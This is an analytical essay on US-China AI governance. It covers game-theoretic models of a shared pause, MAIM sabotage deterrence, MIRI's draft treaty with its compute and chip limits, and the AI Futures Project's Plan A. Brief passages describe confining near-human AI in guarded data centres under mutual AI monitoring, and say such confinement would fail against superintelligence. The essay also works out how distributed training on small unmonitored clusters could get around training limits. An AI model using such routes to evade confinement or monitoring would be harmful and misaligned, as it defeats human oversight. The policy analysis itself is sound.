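If only the leader slows down, catastrophe can become more likely. Gan simulated a rule that capped the monthly risk from the leader's AI. The rule lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% when the leader had no rival, but raised it from 80% to 97% when a rival was racing. This happened because the rule slowed the leader most in the late stages, when AI was most dangerous, and let the follower catch up then. The result bears on Amodei's pacing proposal, which would need either a large lead or some restraint on China.

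### How long a shared pause could last

Gan mainly asks how long two countries would keep a pause if each could cheat in secret. He wanted to test proposals such as Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scheme for a five-year pause by the United States and China. In his example, both countries stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue safety research. The leader has just built AI that can automate machine learning engineering, and the follower is six months behind.

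He gives the countries these payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan's payoffs combine the value of surviving (1), the value of controlling the future (4), the cost of development and the risk of catastrophe. Gan sets that risk at 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. If both keep the pause, they share control equally, so each has a 90% chance of getting 3 (1 for surviving and 2 for half the control). Subtracting 0.2 for waiting leaves an expected payoff of 2.5. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would race without monitoring.

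Monitoring makes cheating less attractive because a country that catches its rival cheating can resume development. The cheat's payoff then falls from 3.2 to 1.0, the payoff from an open race. Complying has a payoff of 2.5, so the chance of discovery must be at least 32% for cheating to be no better. Discovery must also come within the response window. If the follower cheats, this window is the time it needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan assumes at first that the leader can restart immediately.

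The response window shrinks even if both countries comply. Neither side's AI improves, but Gan assumes their stock of chips doubles every six months. A follower that starts to cheat in the second year has far more computing power than one that starts on the first day, so it covers the same gap sooner. Inspectors then have to work faster, at greater cost, to keep the same 32% chance of catching it in time.

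| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Slowest average time to detection that still deters cheating (months) | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0 to each country. The pause is still worth slightly more than that at month 18, but less at month 24. The two are worth the same at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but neither country would be willing to pay for them.

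That date moves a great deal when Gan changes his assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
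| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by breaking it. With monitoring at half the cost, a country that cheated from month 31.8 onward could not catch up before the scheduled restart. Gan's game no longer applies from that point, so month 31.8 does not mark a collapse in cooperation.

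These dates are not forecasts, since Gan calls his inputs illustrative and writes that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome in every version, so the model can show only that cooperation is possible. The shrinking window is a more robust result, appearing in every variant he tried where the window starts above zero, but it depends on growth in computing power. A treaty that also froze the number of chips would remove this cause of the shrinking, though it would require more of both countries.

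### Whether deterring most cheats is enough

A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The governments in Gan's model care about average payoffs, so the 32% chance is enough to deter them. Someone who thinks a single successful breakout would kill everyone would want a much higher chance of discovery. By Gan's formula, cutting the cheat's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is more than three times the most either country would pay for.

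The danger of a race also affects whether a country would carry out its threat to resume one. When Gan replaces the mild risks in his payoffs with those from his simulation, a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, while a 36-month pause that both sides keep has a 2.3% chance. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from breaking out. After about six months of safety research, the risk from a race has fallen enough to make the threat believable again, and cooperation holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

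Greater danger also makes cheating less attractive, as in the stag hunt. If the other numbers in Gan's original example stay the same, breaking out is worth less than complying once a breakout has more than a 34% chance of ending in catastrophe. The worst pairing is therefore a government that thinks the risk is small and a rival that thinks it is large, because the first would be tempted to cheat and the second would be too frightened to respond by racing.

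### Threatening sabotage instead

A frightened government could respond to a breakout by sabotaging the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this threat as a deterrent, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for ASI would start with covert or limited sabotage and escalate if that failed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It adds that something like this may happen by default, because states would fear both that a rival would succeed and that it would lose control of its AI.

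MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence, because it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to take revenge after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and argues that MAIM therefore needs neither a guaranteed ability to retaliate nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. The paper's main red line, meaning the act that would provoke an attack, is fully autonomous AI research by a large fleet of AI systems.

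Critics doubt that anyone could tell when a rival had crossed that line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. This objection has grown stronger as AI agents have taken on more of the research at OpenAI. MIRI also finds the plan circular. The plan's supporters say the threat of sabotage would persuade states to admit inspectors, but without inspectors a state can't tell when to carry out the threat. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, argued that AI might go from automated research to ASI in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react.

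Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put that interval at months to years. They also think a red line can work without being precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. This is a fair answer to the concern about precision, but a blackout is much easier to notice than a change in how a foreign laboratory divides its research between people and machines.

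Another dispute is about how much sabotage would achieve. Developers who discover tampering in a training run can go back to a saved copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. If sabotage only delays a project, a state that expects to dominate the world may accept the delay. Its rival would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would raise the risk of war.

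In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made the related objection that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or an enemy destroys it, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that continued would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and would reveal its intentions to everyone else. They argue that most of the dangers critics describe, including attacks based on bad intelligence, come from the race to ASI and would exist without MAIM. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the premise that one state could gain a decisive lead, given that the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a large one.

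Mutual sabotage may also be a poor outcome, even if it is stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a single round between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

Sabotage looks more useful for supporting a pause than for replacing one. In Gan's model, the only possible response to cheating is to resume the race. An attack that delayed a secret project by three months would give the other side three more months to respond, without requiring it to build dangerous AI itself. MIRI suggests moving the red line back to things that outsiders can see more easily, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of chips. The threat of sabotage would then enforce something close to a treaty limit, though this would mean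 giving up some harmless AI.

Mueller and Mazarr would rather reduce the fear that drives the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict over AI by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the simple games above, if such measures cut the value of winning from 10 to 5, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt at a 5% chance of disaster instead of 10%.

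### Inspections that reveal too much

Gan measures the burden of monitoring by the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control agreements have more often failed because monitoring would make the inspected state less secure. An inspector who can confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. The inspecting state needs to see enough to catch cheating, but the inspected state needs to reveal little enough that the other side would gain nothing by attacking it. No agreement is possible if catching cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow.

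In Coe and Vaynman's model, two rivals could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating. However tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the victim could respond, the inspected state could open itself up until detection was reliable enough. The obstacle is that inspections can also reveal other things the state wants to keep secret.

Their clearest case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, a general arms limit would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because they might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships,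 which spies could count from outside. Cold War agreements also mostly covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

AI has features of both the easy and the hard cases. Frontier data centres are large and few, like the plants that make nuclear fuel, which Coe and Vaynman consider relatively easy to inspect. But the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, and capabilities with such close civilian equivalents need more intrusive inspection. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell what a chip was doing might see company secrets or military plans. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose.

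Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening at data centres run by civilian firms in a country with a free press than at military sites in a closed state. A pause that drove AI work into the armed forces, as Bostrom fears, would therefore be harder to verify. In Gan's example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the first day. The cost would double if a government valued the secrets at stake as highly as the resources it spent on inspection.

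These obstacles can change with domestic politics. In a later book, Vaynman argues that a change of leadership or social unrest can create enough uncertainty for rivals to try an agreement they had avoided. Some accept light monitoring as a hedge, and others take a calculated risk on intensive verification. None of the formal models of AI rivalry discussed here includes this effect, because they treat each country as a single decision-maker with fixed values.

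### Which assumptions matter

The models are most useful for showing which facts would change the answer. When Gan doubled the time that AI would take, at full speed, to get from automating engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, the last month of cooperation moved only from 18.9 to 19.1. When he doubled the cost of monitoring, cooperation became impossible. Cheaper inspections would help someone negotiating this kind of pause more than a better forecast of how fast AI will improve. But the models can't establish what inspections would really cost, or how dangerous the US and Chinese governments believe ASI to be.

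## Treaty designs: what a working ban would contain

Two governments that want to stop short of ASI still have to agree on what must stop and who may check. The most detailed proposal is the fifteen-article draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It commits every party never to build ASI. Because nobody knows how close ASI is, parties must also forbid work that would "materially advance" towards it. The draft defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so under another clause, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build ASI. An accuser then has to prove only the size of the training run.

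### Who would be in charge

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which could take new decisions only by consensus. Under the council, a technical body would track chips, review training runs and classify research. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

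An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, spread power more widely. It proposed an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority of the council could order the inspection of a suspicious site. The later draft requires consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own facilities. The formal procedure for resolving suspicions would therefore be weakest between the two countries most likely to suspect each other, though each would still have its intelligence services, and a veto would itself arouse suspicion.

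The later version is probably closer to what great powers would sign. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests.

### How much training the draft allows

The draft would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

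The upper limit is slightly below the scale of some good models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so no treaty could recall the copies. The draft therefore lets people keep running old models but caps further training of them at 10²³ FLOP.

A limit on chips supports the limits on training. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a training run uses half of that capacity, 16 chips perform

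16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that rate they reach 10²² FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. They need 100 times as long, about four years, to reach 10²⁴.

Lower-precision arithmetic shortens these times. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less exact but often good enough for training, so the same cluster's times would fall to one week and two years. The draft counts operations the same way at any precision, so 8-bit numbers would let a developer reach the limit sooner but not fit a larger run under it. Newer chips can also work with 4-bit numbers. If a whole run could use them, 16 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year.

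Larger clusters are much faster. The last column gives the schedule on which Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, 16-bit | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, 8-bit | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 2 years | year 2 |
| 100 | 8 months | 4 months | day 100 |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 12 days | day 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 1.2 days | day 1 |
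| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.8 hours | day 1 |

This schedule conflicts with the draft itself, which gives every party 120 days to find all its clusters of more than 16 chips and move them into declared facilities. If the smallest clusters take two years to find, many countries would unintentionally break the agreement in its first months, and deliberate violations would be harder to distinguish from administrative delays.

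The chip limit also fits poorly with the rule on old models. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take years to train a forbidden model from scratch, but with 8-bit numbers it could in about ten weeks make a forbidden change to an existing model, using 10²³ FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues fear sudden advances in this kind of further training because there might be little warning. They accept that the limit might have to fall to eight chips, the number the book called clearly safe, but that would only double the time to about twenty weeks.

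Someone could also split a large training run among several small clusters. Ten clusters of 16 chips, working together perfectly, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks. The draft forbids owners from linking clusters this way and bans research into training methods that would work well across scattered machines.

### What people would give up

Under the draft, people could keep using existing chatbots. The technical body could also exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and other narrow uses, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. The main loss would be the next generations of general-purpose models and whatever cures or discoveries they would have produced. Bostrom tries to measure this loss in his argument about delay. Scher and colleagues accept it, along with losses to industry and financial markets.

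A ban would probably be more burdensome now than when they wrote. They let people run existing models freely because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance ASI research much. They warned that once a model could automate a substantial part of AI development, an agreement would have to control inference too, which would be more invasive. AI agents now do much of OpenAI's research, so an agreement signed today would have to restrict what people do with the best existing models, or at least monitor it closely.

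### Control of chips and research

Governments would track every AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Owners could keep their chips but would have to admit inspectors and switch the chips off whenever inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction.

Parties could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. Sales of chip-making equipment would need approval from both the United States and China, even when the buyer had joined, because a state could otherwise join, build factories and then leave. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without signing, much as it already admits nuclear inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

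Since better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, the draft also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on better ways to design and manufacture AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities.

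Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this because few people can do the work. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments would track where former AI researchers work, interview them, place American and Chinese auditors inside the riskiest organisations, and give whistleblowers asylum.

This approach works less well as machines take over the research. There would be fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers, so the research ban would depend more on controlling chips.

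### Enforcement and withdrawal

A government that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation, which the accused would have to give within five days. It could then ask for an inspection. If the violation continued, other parties could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacking party would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

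The other parties would promise in advance not to retaliate, though that promise might not hold if, for example, China bombed a data centre in Texas. The promise is the main difference from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks and his co-authors, in which the target never agrees to anything. But the draft also permits attacks on states that have not joined, citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, so applying it to a training run would stretch its meaning considerably.

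A party could leave after 12 months' notice, but only by surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would remain open to attack if it then worked towards ASI. Scher and colleagues concede that withdrawal is hard to prevent. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The researchers mention stronger mechanisms that their draft leaves out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

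### When the halt would end

The agreement would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on ASI. They also want strong protection against misuse and theft, and a single, globally monitored project to build ASI. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Changing the agreement would require consensus in the council, so either superpower could keep the halt in place.

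The condition about alignment is hard to satisfy. Researchers could succeed for years with models below 10²⁴ FLOP and still not know whether their methods would work on far more capable ones. The halt would remove the pressure to hurry, but it would keep researchers away from the systems they most needed to understand. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last for decades. They admit leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building ASI themselves.

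### Plan A: a slower route to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project expects any agreement to break down if it lasts too long. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario that the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 and allow superintelligence in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

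Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of new chips, locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and put them in data centres that each side can audit. Companies continue to train better models, but only up to a shared capability ceiling. Both countries raise the ceiling together until AI is about as able as the best human minds.

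During the pause, a huge number of these systems work on alignment and other problems. Nobody has to trust them completely, because they run in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Alexander says such confinement would fail against a true superintelligence, so his plan depends on stopping at the right level of capability. Scher and colleagues think nobody can identify that level in advance, and they also doubt that early AGI would be both capable enough to solve alignment and safe enough to use.

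Plan A gives up much less than a halt would. In the scenario, economies grow by more than 100% in some years, and medicine advances quickly. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor.

Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Arms control agreements often fail within decades. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might gain a dangerous lead in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a university's equipment could train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues accept that such dangers exist but would address the last one by banning the research.

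### What critics say about Plan A

The two plans treat research in opposite ways. Plan A requires companies to publish the research behind their models so that nobody can build a secret lead. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the "beating heart" of the scheme. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that somebody would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted spreading such knowledge to be a crime.

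The group replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though it was open to stricter rules if there was support for them and a way to limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments both held a very efficient algorithm in secret, each could cheat by running it without the other knowing. But publication makes a breakthrough on small machines more likely. The plan tries to reduce that risk by getting most progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms.

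That choice requires many more chips. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a collapse of the treaty before alignment is solved as particularly worrying, because the plan calls for building more data centres in the meantime, so both countries would start racing from a much stronger position. Gan's model, in which growing computing power shrinks the response window, points to the same problem.

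The United States may also be reluctant to accept the plan. Alexander thinks China would accept because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would gain access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the United States is least likely to make. Friedman also argues that Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

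Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would also give up the American lead. That loss is easier for them to defend, because under a halt neither country could build ASI. This would reassure a president who feared ASI, but not one who expected it to secure American dominance.

### Getting rid of the chips

Both plans leave many AI chips in working order, so a country that expelled the inspectors could start training at once. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would exceed the draft's limit in under six hours. Training ASI might take far more computation than the limit allows, but nobody knows how much. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, would take the same cluster about eight months with 16-bit numbers, and a cluster of a million chips about three weeks. Other governments would have to notice and act within that time.

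A stricter agreement would require destroying the chips and closing the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed, and others would probably notice. The supply chain would be fairly easy to dismantle because so few companies are in it. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

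A milder version would ban new AI chips and let the existing ones wear out, which usually takes a few years. Factories could keep making phone processors, but inspectors would still have to check that they made nothing else.

In their draft, Scher and colleagues reject both versions. They believe governments can track chips well enough, and they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. The AI Futures Project has been more open to a long shutdown, which it calls Plan S. In the discussion of its announcement, it called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

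Scrapping declared chips would make hidden ones more valuable. One branch of the Plan A scenario gives a secret Chinese project about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million, so the project would fall far behind the legal ones. If governments had scrapped every declared chip, the same project would be the most powerful in the world, and it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about an hour. Scrapping chips therefore works best if governments first search thoroughly for hidden ones, and if they do it soon, while there are fewer to find.

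A treaty could instead restrict the supply of chips heavily but leave research on algorithms mostly alone. A contributor to the discussion thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would avoid most of the controls on researchers, but by the end of that time a dangerous model might need very little hardware.

### Surveillance and state power

Many critics of Plan A said its rules on chips would create a surveillance state. Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, much as the makers and sellers of addictive medicines already do in the United States. He guessed that the AI chip industry would go from about an average level of regulation to being among the most heavily regulated 5% of American industries, and that most other people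 would barely notice.

A ban would not need to restrict home computers for some time. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. If production of these devices approached twice its current level, governments might have to tax them or redesign their chips so that they could not train AI.

Plan A would ban new models whose files anyone can download after 2030. Alexander acknowledges that this would be a real loss of freedom. He also worries that a government might adopt the ban but leave out the parts of the plan that spread power, such as publishing algorithms and sharing compute with other countries.

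His comparison with medicines is persuasive for factories and data centres. It does not cover the most troubling part of the MIRI draft, which would control what scientists may teach and publish and would track where they work. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. AI research is also much more widespread than nuclear weapons research and has many more peaceful uses.

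Scher and colleagues say such powers could be abused but think the present course is worse. They write that if a private company built an ASI that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Restricting several thousand specialists now could also avoid the need to monitor everyone's computers once better algorithms make them dangerous.

This is the best argument for the research ban, but it holds only if the ban stops progress. If researchers elsewhere kept finding better algorithms, the world could end up with both kinds of control. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards such as narrow powers and joint international control, but these would do little to protect a Chinese scientist whose own government was misusing the rules.

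### Starting without political will

Neither group thinks governments would adopt its plan today. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 the United States and China were not worried enough about ASI to agree to a halt. In Plan A's scenario, the idea stays politically unthinkable until a crisis in 2028 or 2029 makes it attractive. AI Futures Project wants a detailed plan ready by then, though its *Additional research for Plan A* still reports "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

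Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They would then open direct lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems, and warn each other before large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The agreement would not take effect until the fourth stage. The fifth stage would be for solving the problems that make ASI dangerous, and the sixth for building it safely.

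Each early step would be useful even if the next one failed. But *A Tentative Draft* advises against starting with smaller steps, because the danger may not become much clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that delay means more chips to find and more capable models to control. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing START, their first treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, in 1991. Talks that opened in 2027 and took as long would finish in 2036. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if nobody intervenes.

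## Measurements of how long computing power stays a point of control

Both treaty designs rely on controlling chips, which works only while frontier training needs many thousands of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that developers want so many because spending more on compute has reliably made models more capable and also lets researchers run more experiments. A government that controlled the chips could therefore slow both kinds of progress, although better algorithms gradually weaken any limit on compute.

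### Who makes the chips and who has them

The supply of AI chips also depends on a few companies besides TSMC and ASML. The chips' most expensive component is a fast type of memory that mostly comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes memory as perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. The main exception is Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under American export controls and builds its chips through a separate supply chain. Huawei's chips made up about 6% of the total in 2025.

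Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so most of Epoch AI's estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 either way. Its *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that Google's chips alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, the world's stock would reach 35 to 40 million by the end of 2026. Inspectors who found 99.9% of those chips would still miss at least 35,000. A single owner with all the missed chips in one place could exceed the draft treaty's upper training limit in less than a day.

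Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The largest single site had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI found that this figure was doubling every seven months, which would put it above a million by now.

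Less is public about training runs. Figures from Peter Barnett, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, imply that training a frontier model in 2025 took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP (Barnett, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). The record site of June 2025 could have done 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days with 16-bit numbers. Developers therefore had the hardware for much larger runs then, and they have far more of it now.

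### How fast a fixed limit weakens

The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well language models predict text. The researchers fitted a formula that related the results to model size, the amount of training data and the date, and attributed the improvement that scale could not explain to better algorithms. They found that the compute needed for a given result had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did.

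Suppose a treaty fixed the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and research kept making training three times as efficient each year. The middle column below shows how much compute it would take to match a run at that limit using the methods available when the treaty was signed. The last column shows how far the limit would have to fall to keep capability constant.

| Years after signing | Worth of a run at 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit needed to keep capability constant |
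|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

After two years, the fixed limit would allow training equivalent to 9 times as much computing as at the start. After five years it would allow the equivalent of 243 times as much, which is beyond the frontier runs of 2025. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which the draft allows without permission, would match the largest run allowed at the start. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years.

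Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. After five years, a fixed limit on computing power would allow training equivalent to about 20 times the original limit if the halving time is 14 months, and about 4,100 times if it is 5 months.

Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes even more to it. If every doubling of efficiency counts equally, the switch to the transformer from an older design, the LSTM, accounted for 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. A treaty could therefore lose little of its margin for years and then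 lose several years' worth because of one publication.

The same research found much smaller gains in small training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. If that pattern continued at larger scales, a low limit would weaken more slowly than a high one. But the lower threshold in MIRI's draft is a million times the compute used in those runs, so the experiments can't show how quickly that threshold would weaken.

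### Why AI gets cheaper even faster

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The compute needed for training need not fall at the same rate, because the cost also falls when hardware gets cheaper and when developers find cheaper ways to run a finished model. Such estimates vary greatly with the test and the level of performance, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

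The threefold estimate is the relevant one for a limit set in FLOP, because such a limit counts operations regardless of their price. Prices affect how many people could afford to break the limit. According to Epoch AI, computation per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress a year, that would cut the cost of training a model to a given level of capability about fourfold a year, so a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $100,000 in five years. Hardware may not keep improving at this rate, because part of the gain came from using less precise numbers. AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room to go lower.

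### Ways around a limit on training runs

Chips in a large training run normally sit close together because they constantly exchange results. Newer methods for distributed training, such as DiLoCo, let groups of chips work apart and communicate much less often. Barnett warns that progress in distributed training could seriously undermine limits on the size of training runs.

The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If about 200 such clusters worked together without losing any speed, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year with 8-bit numbers. Together they would have cost about $100 million in 2025, which many governments and companies could afford. They would contain 3,200 chips, about one in every 5,000 that existed at the start of 2026. In practice, slow connections would waste some of their capacity, and the organisers would have to keep 200 sites secret.

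Developers can also improve a model after its main training. Fine-tuning adds a smaller amount of training. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o-series, get better results by doing more computation on each question. Scher and colleagues see the growth of inference, the computation used to run a trained model, as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on huge training runs.

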